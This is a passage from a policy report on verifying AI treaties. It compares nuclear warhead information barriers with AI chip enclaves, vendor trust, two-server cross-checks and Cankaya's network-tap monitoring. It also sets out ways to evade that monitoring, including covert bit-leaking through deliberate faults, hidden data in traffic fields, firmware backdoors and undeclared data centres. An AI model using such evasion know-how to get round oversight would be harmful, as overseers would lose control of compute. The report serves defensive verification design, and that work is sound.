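TRIS used ordinary PC processors, which can do far more than compare 16 numbers. Every unneeded function gives the inspector something else to examine. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), from Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, compared three kinds of chip by cost and unneeded functions. A custom chip can leave out everything the task doesn't require, but it is expensive to develop. A general-purpose processor is cheap but has many extra functions. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a configurable chip like Actel's ProASIC3, falls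 between the two.

The two laboratories' joint study, *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), concentrates on how an inspector could come to trust equipment from the host. It suggests its conclusions would probably also apply to a host examining an inspector's equipment.

Brotz describes how such an examination could work. The two sides first agree on a complete list of what the equipment may do. Engineers then turn the list into a circuit diagram, the diagram into a list of connections, and the connections into the layout of a circuit board. At each stage, the inspector checks that the new version does everything the previous one did and nothing more. Once the inspector trusts a finished version, they can easily check later copies by confirming that the hashes match exactly.

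The first examination of each version is much harder. An inspector can check a simple circuit by looking at its wiring, but what a programmable chip does depends on the data stored in it. Brotz says that comparing how two versions function will probably leave some doubt, and that many of the necessary tools do not exist. He proposes testing new tools by planting changes in a design and counting how many they find, much as the Bochum researchers did with chip designs. His paper proposes a way to organise the research but does not report results from a finished method.

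### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid complexity by building an information barrier, IBX II, around an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Kütt said that scientists can "literally check every transistor in the circuit".

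The chip's age should also make it more trustworthy. In the 1970s nobody expected the 6502 to be used for inspecting warheads, so its designers are very unlikely to have added a backdoor for that purpose. The computer is also so slow and has so little memory that a complicated hidden program would be hard to fit in.

The researchers connected the computer to a standard gamma-ray detector using two circuit cards of their own design. The instrument records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes in a typical inspection, and sorts them into 12 bands for comparison with a template. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

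To test it, they used a cobalt source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium source to make a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. Glaser and colleagues later described a test in which a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball passed all 100 measurements. They also proposed storing the secret template on a punched card, because a simple electromechanical reader would be easier to examine than electronic storage.

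The age argument works only if the chip really is old. The 6502 is still in production, so a host could install a new chip with an extra circuit and claim it was from 1982. Kütt and Glaser planned to study how X-ray microscopes or evidence of a chip's age could prevent this, but had not yet shown that either would work. Their prototype also contains parts whose designs are far less well known than the 6502's, including a commercial high-voltage module, though they say simpler components could replace it.

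Other designs remove electronics from the critical part of the measurement. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes one that uses physical effects to confirm a warhead's fingerprint without recording its secrets.

### What inspectors used under treaties

No treaty has relied on the laboratory prototypes above to verify a warhead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the later strategic arms reduction treaties, START and New START, used much simpler equipment. Seager and colleagues report that inspectors supplied their own radiation detectors under INF and START.

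This was possible because the treaties mainly limited missiles and bombers, which are large enough to count. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that even a limit on deployed warheads worked by assigning a number of warheads to each missile or bomber, without identifying individual warheads. New START allowed only neutron counts, mainly to show that particular objects contained no nuclear material. These counts reveal almost nothing about a bomb's design, so the host had little need for an information barrier.

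Under New START, according to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead, and the host could then spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it while the inspectors watched. The host also stored the equipment between inspections and could have had time to tamper with it. The inspectors mostly checked that the radiation counter responded to a known source, and did little or nothing to look for altered software.

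The two sides could tolerate this weak check because a false reading on a few objects would probably not have hidden a large violation, and because both also had satellites to watch the missiles. None of these treaties is still in force. The United States left INF in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026.

One American information barrier measured a classified object in front of Russian visitors, according to Glaser and colleagues. This was probably at a demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000. The host had certified the machine, but the visitors could not authenticate it, so they had to take the Americans' word that its lights were accurate.

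| Equipment | What it measured | Supplier | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF and START detectors | Radiation from weapons covered by the treaties | Inspector | Used under treaties |
| New START counters | Neutrons, mainly to show that no nuclear material was present | Inspector, in the procedure above | Used under a treaty |
| Los Alamos barrier, 2000 | Attributes of nuclear material | Host | Shown to Russian visitors who could not authenticate it |
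| TRIS | Gamma rays in 16 bands | Host | Three generations of laboratory development |
| IBX II | Gamma rays in 12 bands | University researchers | Laboratory prototype |

### Has anyone proved that an electronic system is safe?

There is still no accepted way to prove that a complete electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) says that the absence of hidden backdoors in information barriers "may never be satisfactorily proven". Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had successfully authenticated an information barrier, and Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem in 2024.

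Mathematicians can prove that a small program matches its specification, and arms control researchers have tried such methods. But the proof assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly and that the installed program is the one the mathematicians examined.

Arms control has never required inspectors to have complete proof that equipment is trustworthy. Kouzes and colleagues expected the cost of authentication to rise steeply with the level of confidence, which could approach but never reach 100%. Kouzes and Fuller divided authentication into five levels, from none to the most that governments could reasonably afford. A government judging an enclave would also have to decide how much authentication to require, but the nuclear studies do not show that an ordinary commercial chip would reach the higher levels.

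### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks down

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. An inspector who spent one second on each transistor would finish the 6502 in about 70 minutes and the H100 in about 2,500 years. Computers can do much of this work, and a designer who knew the whole circuit could check its parts in groups. But the H100's complexity still makes it harder to inspect, because a hidden function may depend on how distant parts of the chip interact, and the chip's design is secret.

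Nuclear engineers could choose a simpler processor because their calculation was tiny. IBX II compares 12 numbers with 12 others. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces, so a 6502 would be too slow to run one. The governments could use older chips for less critical jobs around the test, but the model itself has to run on a chip far too complex to check in this way.

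Vendors also have more power over enclaves than they had over TRIS. TRIS contained commercial processors, but their makers did not certify its results and held no keys that could forge them. A processor maker could have cheated only by altering the chip before it was sold. An enclave's vendor can also sign new firmware or certify a false key long after the sale. Brotz defines the supplier by who last had the equipment alone, so the definition does not cover this power. Even if a Chinese laboratory guarded an Nvidia server from the day it arrived, Nvidia would still control part of the evidence.

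When inspectors measure a warhead, both sides can know exactly how the test works, and only the host has a secret to protect. An AI test with secret questions is harder because both sides have secrets, so each has to certify the machine as well as authenticate it.

One advantage of AI chips is that they are mass-produced. Kouzes and Fuller suggested that an inspector could anonymously buy a copy of widely sold software and compare it with the copy in the instrument. China could likewise buy GPUs through ordinary dealers and compare them with those in the test server. This might expose a special version made for the treaty, but it would miss a backdoor in every chip or a key that the vendor had copied.

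## Arrangements under which a rival might accept vendor hardware

A state can use hardware from a chip vendor it doesn't fully trust if the test depends less on the vendor's signature. Joint custody of signing keys, a vendor in a third country, or chips chosen from ordinary stock would each remove only some of the vendor's powers. Running the same test on an American and a Chinese chip would protect the result even if one chip gave false results, though both chips would have access to the secrets. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has gone furthest, with a design that doesn't rely on vendors' signatures at all, but it is still a working draft and covers only data centres that governments have declared.

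### How much assurance is enough

Harack is the most optimistic about existing enclaves. He thinks they are "probably enough to get us started", and that AI companies and government institutes could already use the approach from the OpenMined demonstration at scale. But he limits this to work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. For state secrets, he would add a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. He expects a more complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

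The neutral data centre would still need chips, and Scher and Thiergart point out that both sides would need confidence in every supplier, including Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and the memory maker Micron. They think this might take years of collaboration, but also say that several layers of standard security could be enough even if the AI chips were insecure.

Ansari argues that the hardware only has to make evasion cost more than compliance for companies and non-state groups, but that tampering by a state with its own chip-analysis laboratory has to leave evidence an inspector could find. He thinks this is enough because even a state would struggle to physically edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. He considers a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture the more serious threat from states, since it would affect a whole production run.

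Cankaya doubts that anyone will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". He advises researchers to give much lower priority to AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Each state would instead trust only its own simple devices, and the devices would check each other. In support, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

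Harack and Cankaya disagree less than they seem to, because they have different cases in mind. Harack starts from a commercial model and willing participants, while Cankaya assumes that a government and all its companies are working together to cheat, with some of the best hackers in the world. Both could be right about the same Nvidia server, depending on what the two governments put into it.

### Dividing the vendor's powers

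Cryptographers can create a signing key in shares, so that several holders must cooperate to produce a signature and nobody ever has the whole key. Nvidia, a Chinese institute and a neutral body could each hold a share of two such keys, one that certifies treaty chips and one that signs their firmware. Nvidia could then not certify a chip that doesn't exist or release tampered firmware by itself, so a secret American order to Nvidia would achieve little.

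Choosing how many signatures to require is difficult. If any two of the three holders can sign, the United States only has to win over the neutral body. If all three must sign, either side can block an urgent repair, and might do so if it were secretly exploiting the flaw. The Chinese institute would also have to examine firmware well enough to know what it was approving. Joint custody would not affect copies of the chips' own secrets. If AMD can recreate a processor's secret, it can forge that processor's reports under a certificate that everybody properly signed.

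Chips already on sale are harder to bring under joint custody. A verifier can ignore Nvidia's top-level certificate, but the chip will still accept firmware signed with Nvidia's key. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to revoke keys so that a chosen verifier, rather than an untrusted vendor, has the authority to approve code. The model's owner would object if the verifier alone held this authority, so two rivals would want to share it. If the transfer were impossible, Nvidia would have to make a special batch of chips for the treaty, which would give it a good opportunity to tamper with them.

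Ansari discusses a related idea, in which several governments must sign before a large training run can start. He rates it as speculative and says no prototype exists. His open questions include who chooses the signatories and what happens if one of them doesn't respond. Both questions would also arise with attestation keys.

Buying from a third country would remove both rivals' direct legal authority over the vendor. Baker and colleagues name four AI chip designers that have built or announced enclaves: Nvidia and Google (American), Huawei (Chinese) and Graphcore (British). China might see little advantage in a British vendor, since Britain is a close American ally and has its own law for secretly ordering changes to products. A company in a more neutral country would still have all the technical powers Nvidia has now, and its own government could put pressure on it. One of the rivals could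 also secretly own it, as the CIA owned Crypto AG in Switzerland. The company would probably depend on some of the same factories and memory suppliers as Nvidia.

Signatures from two vendors help only if both vouch for the same thing. In an ordinary test server, Intel and Nvidia vouch for different things. If the parties could replace the Intel processor with a Chinese one, China could be confident that the GPU's certificate had been properly checked, but not that the GPU worked as Nvidia claimed. The American developer's weights would also pass through a Chinese processor on their way to the GPU.

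Choosing chips from ordinary stock addresses a different danger, that the vendor prepares special chips for the test. China could buy the GPUs anonymously from dealers in several countries. Suppose the server needs eight GPUs, China buys each one separately, and one altered GPU is enough to falsify the result. To have an even chance of getting an altered GPU into the server, Nvidia would have to alter about 8% of all the GPUs on sale, or more than 80,000 in every million, and each altered GPU would be evidence against the company.

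China should choose the Nvidia chips whether it is the verifier or the prover, because it is at risk from an American vendor in both cases. If the verifier always chose, the United States would supply the chips that hold a Chinese model's weights whenever it was the verifier. The United States would need protection against Chinese tampering after the purchase. China could buy more chips than the test required, and American engineers could pick some at random to take home and examine. Scientists at Los Alamos proposed a similar procedure for warhead detectors.

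| Arrangement | Powers it removes or weakens | Powers it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Joint custody of signing keys | Certifying invented chips and signing tampered firmware alone | Retained copies of chip secrets, altered silicon |
| Vendor in a third country | Legal compulsion by either rival | Every technical power, plus infiltration and pressure from the vendor's own government |
| Two vendors' signatures in one server | Almost none, because each vouches for a different part | Nearly all, for both vendors |
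| Chips from ordinary stock | Preparing special chips for the test | Backdoors in every chip, retained secrets, firmware signed later |
| The same test on each side's chips | Falsifying a result alone | Leaking secrets, blocking a result |

Joint custody and ordinary stock would complement each other if the parties could change the keys on a chip after buying it. Chips that both sides openly design and inspect, such as the security processor in the flexHEG proposal, could remove more of the vendor's powers but would take years to develop.

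### One test on two chips

Suppose that China is again testing an American model with secret questions, in an isolated room in a third country. This time the room contains two servers, one with Nvidia GPUs and an Intel processor, and the other with Huawei's Ascend chips. The test could run as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a testing program and prepare a version for each server.
2. The American developer loads the same weights onto both servers, and the Chinese laboratory loads the same questions. Each server hashes the weights and checks them against the hash of the model that the developer intends to release.
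3. Each server puts the questions to the model and works out whether it passes or fails.
4. A simple circuit compares the two answers. If they match, it lights a green lamp for a pass or a red one for a fail. If they differ, it shows only that there is no result.

The last circuit needs just a few logic gates, so engineers from both countries could check all of it.

If the model should fail but the Nvidia server reports a pass, the Huawei server will report a fail and the circuit will release nothing. A false pass would require both servers to give the same wrong answer. Huawei has no obvious reason to help a dangerous American model pass, nor does Nvidia to make a safe one fail. One state could still have compromised both vendors. This is plausible, because Snowden's documents described the NSA breaking into servers at Huawei's headquarters.

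However, the second server makes secrets less safe. Suppose each server has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. A false result would require both to be compromised, so adding the second server would cut that risk from 10% to 1% or less. But the risk that some chip in the room is set up to leak the weights or the questions would rise from 10% to 19%, because that takes only one compromised server.

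Confidentiality would then depend on the room instead of the chips, so the parties would have to control every signal, power cable, person and object that left it. A compromised chip could have access to all the secrets and still do no harm if it had no way to send them out. But the American developer would still be loading its weights onto Huawei hardware, and Washington might find that harder to accept than any technical weakness. Beijing would have the same objection to the Nvidia server when the United States tested a Chinese model.

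Either side can also block a result. The Nvidia server could report a pass whenever a model was about to fail. This would never produce a false pass, but it would spare the developer a recorded failure. The treaty could forbid the release of any model without a result, but China could then block the release of a safe American model by making the Huawei server report a fail. Observers outside the room could not distinguish the two kinds of sabotage, because the circuit shows only that the servers disagree.

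If two servers gave different answers, a third from another country would show which one was the exception. If the treaty accepted any two matching answers, no vendor could block a result alone, but two that colluded could release a false one. If it required all three to match, false results would be less likely, but any one vendor could block a result. Two governments that worried more about missing a dangerous model than about delay should require all three.

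Honest servers might also disagree, because different chips round numbers differently and add them in a different order, which can change a model's answers. If a model fails at 700 correct answers to 1,000 dangerous questions, one server might count 699 and the other 701. The parties could rerun tests that score near the limit, or try to make both servers do exactly the same arithmetic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) demonstrates software that reproduces a model's output down to the last bit without the original type of chip. The software needs a record of the original run's setup, such as the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. The demonstration covered several Nvidia GPUs, so matching Nvidia's results with Huawei's would need a separate trial.

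### How Cankaya would check a whole data centre

Cankaya applies the same cross-checking principle to the continuous use of AI in a data centre. His system records everything that enters and leaves a group of servers, in a form that reveals nothing to the verifier. The verifier later picks random parts of the record for examination.

The recording device is a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable. The tap hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. Because the verifier supplies the tap, the prover has to check that the tap sends nothing except hashes. It can do this with an optical splitter, which consists of two glass fibres fused together so that light from one enters both. The splitter gives the prover an exact copy of whatever the tap sends, which the prover can compare with hashes it calculates itself. A splitter has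 no circuits to tamper with, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that only the verifier then has to trust the tap's processor.

Cankaya and colleagues describe a more complete version for the main connection between a data centre and the outside world. The prover could hide messages in parts of the traffic that nobody can check later, such as the arbitrary numbers at the start of a connection, so the device overwrites these with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing the random numbers alone, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. This should make it very hard to get the results of forbidden work out through the tapped cables, but it doesn't stop the prover from running that work inside the data centre.

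The examination takes place in a sealed room at the prover's site:

1. The verifier chooses some of the recorded hashes at random and sends its choice into the room over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser and no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser, so it cannot send anything back.
2. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes. Splitters deliver identical copies to at least three separate computers, of which the prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
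3. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the AI computation, and judges whether it followed the rules.
4. The computers compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.
5. If they agree, the verdict leaves through a gateway that the prover controls. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, and can change its timing, which removes any message hidden in either. Another splitter lets the verifier's computer confirm that the gateway has not changed the verdict.

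Checking a large model's work by repeating it takes powerful chips, and the best ones may well come from Nvidia. Cankaya proposes having a simple trusted computer use such a chip without trusting it. The trusted computer gives the chip the input but not the prover's claimed output, then compares the chip's output with the claim. A compromised chip cannot copy an output it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation correctly to produce a match. China could therefore use an Nvidia GPU without relying on Nvidia's certificates, attestation keys or reference values.

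This method works only if there is a claimed answer to compare with. When China first puts secret questions to an American model, nobody has recorded the answers, so the parties would have to rely on different chips giving the same answer, as in the test with two servers.

Cankaya's rule that nothing leaves without agreement creates a small leak. The verifier's computer sees the prover's secrets and can prevent a verdict by disagreeing on purpose. The verifier outside can read a missing verdict as a 1 and a normal one as a 0, so 256 examinations could leak a 256-bit key. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a maximum rate of faults and to investigate if it is exceeded.

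Limiting how often a computer can disagree can considerably reduce how much information it leaks. In 100 examinations, a computer that could disagree any number of times could send 100 bits. If it could disagree at most twice, there would be only 5,051 possible patterns of faults, enough to send about 12 bits. But the limit has to allow for genuine malfunctions, and Cankaya lists the acceptable amount of leakage among his open questions.

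### Costs and unproven parts

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, these targets, which are not cost estimates, would be $300 million and $30 million. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of the device for the main connection to cost about as much to develop as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively little for parts. Equipping and guarding a real data centre would cost far more.

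Much of the equipment has commercial precedents. Stock exchanges, telephone companies and armed forces already tap their networks, and the Frankfurt exchange used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. But Cankaya says nobody has yet built a fixed-circuit version of the part that cleans up network traffic, which would be harder to attack than the reprogrammed network switch researchers have used so far. Engineers are still testing whether splitters work at the speeds of the fastest links inside an AI data centre. Cankaya also doesn't know how best to install the equipment securely, supply the sealed room with power, or make sure an alarm reaches the verifier.

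The sealed room has to be extremely secure, because the verifier's own computer handles the prover's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. It might hold only three racks of servers, few enough to guard intensively. The cross-check also fails if all three computers have the same flaw, so Cankaya wants them to have different hardware, software and suppliers. That may be difficult, since a few factories make most advanced chips and much of the world's server software comes from the same open-source projects.

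In an online discussion of the draft with Cankaya, one reader also argued that making every computation exactly repeatable would be a huge burden on honest and dishonest users alike. Cankaya replied that running a finished model is normally repeatable already if the conditions stay fixed, and the reader accepted this. Training is harder to repeat exactly. Cankaya would begin by checking how finished models are used, and would rely on testing new models after training until better checks are ready.

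False alarms are a more serious objection. Deciding whether somebody used a model for a forbidden purpose takes judgement, and the software that makes these decisions will make mistakes. A cheater could keep its violations rare enough to resemble those mistakes, until the verifier got used to dismissing them. This weakens the assumption, borrowed from work on covert adversaries, that a state will not risk being caught cheating even once. Cankaya wants to measure the usual false alarms in advance, but he leaves the procedure for investigating them to others.

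### Data centres that nobody declares

Taps work only in buildings where someone has installed them. Another reader pointed out that a government could work with its own companies to build a data centre that the verifier didn't know about, so the system would need a chip-tracking method that both sides trusted. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but considered it outside the scope of his design, and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

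A state with two million AI chips might declare 95% of them, pass every examination, and use the other 100,000 however it liked. Similarly, a state could evade a test of a single model by secretly training a forbidden model and never submitting it.

Tracking chips would make the two governments depend on vendors again, because the companies that design and sell the chips have the best records of how many exist. Nvidia or Huawei could leave some out at its government's request. But a false sales record should be riskier than a false certificate, because the factory, the memory supplier and the customer all have records that might contradict it. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen facilities made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, which makes a register more practical than it would be for goods made in many factories. He also mentions that infrared imaging can detect the heat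 from an undeclared data centre. But he warns that chip manufacturing may not stay so concentrated, and China is working hard to expand its own.

### Matching the arrangement to the stakes

Before choosing an arrangement, a government should assess the harm from a false result and the harm from a leak separately, because reducing one risk can increase the other. A model whose weights are already public, for example, could run on both an Nvidia and a Huawei server without much worry, because only the questions would need to stay secret. The two governments could use such a model to practise the procedure and find out how often honest servers disagree.

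| Agreement | Cost of an undetected breach | Arrangement a rival might accept | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests of public or older models | Small | One ordinary enclave, or one server from each side | Enclaves are available now |
| Compulsory tests before a commercial release | A dangerous model reaches the public, or valuable weights leak | An isolated room, fixed firmware, chips from ordinary stock, and a second run on the rival's chips | The hardware exists, but the procedure needs trials |
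| Limits on how declared data centres use AI | A growing advantage for the cheater | Cankaya's taps and cross-checks, with inspections and a register of chips | Prototypes and hostile testing still needed |
| Limits whose secret breach could be decisive | Possibly a permanent military advantage | All the preceding checks, plus a search for undeclared data centres using intelligence and other evidence | Not available |

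Commercial enclaves make most sense for voluntary tests, because a government that doubts the result can ignore it and a developer that fears a leak can withhold its best model. Ansari likewise finds that enclaves best fit domestic regulation and industry's own commitments. For a treaty, he puts more weight on physical inspection and on mechanisms that still need research.

Compulsory tests give the vendor's home state more reason to cheat. If a test decides whether a company may sell its most valuable product, the verifier should not rely on one vendor alone for the result. The second server puts secrets at more risk, so it is worth using only if the parties can control the room. If they can't, a Chinese developer would be better off with one server whose chips it had chosen, and the United States would have to accept a less certain result.

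The strictest requirements apply to agreements such as a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Harack mentions a permanent loss of human control and a decisive military advantage as possible dangers. The verifier would need to detect a breach early enough to respond, because discovering a forged certificate five years later would be little use if the cheater had already gained that advantage. No state is likely to rely on another country's chip vendor when its survival is at risk.

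Time also matters in choosing between new chips and equipment added to existing ones. Ansari cites an estimate that monitoring mechanisms inside chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to deploy widely. Cankaya wants his system to be deployable in weeks or months, which is optimistic because parts of it haven't been built. But taps and splitters could be ready much sooner than new chips, because they don't require replacing the chips already in data centres.

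Governments could start with low-stakes tests and move to stricter arrangements as they gained experience. They would learn a good deal about equipment failures, false alarms and how to settle disputes, but much less about whether a vendor was honest, because a state that planned to misuse its vendor would have good reason to wait until the stakes were higher.
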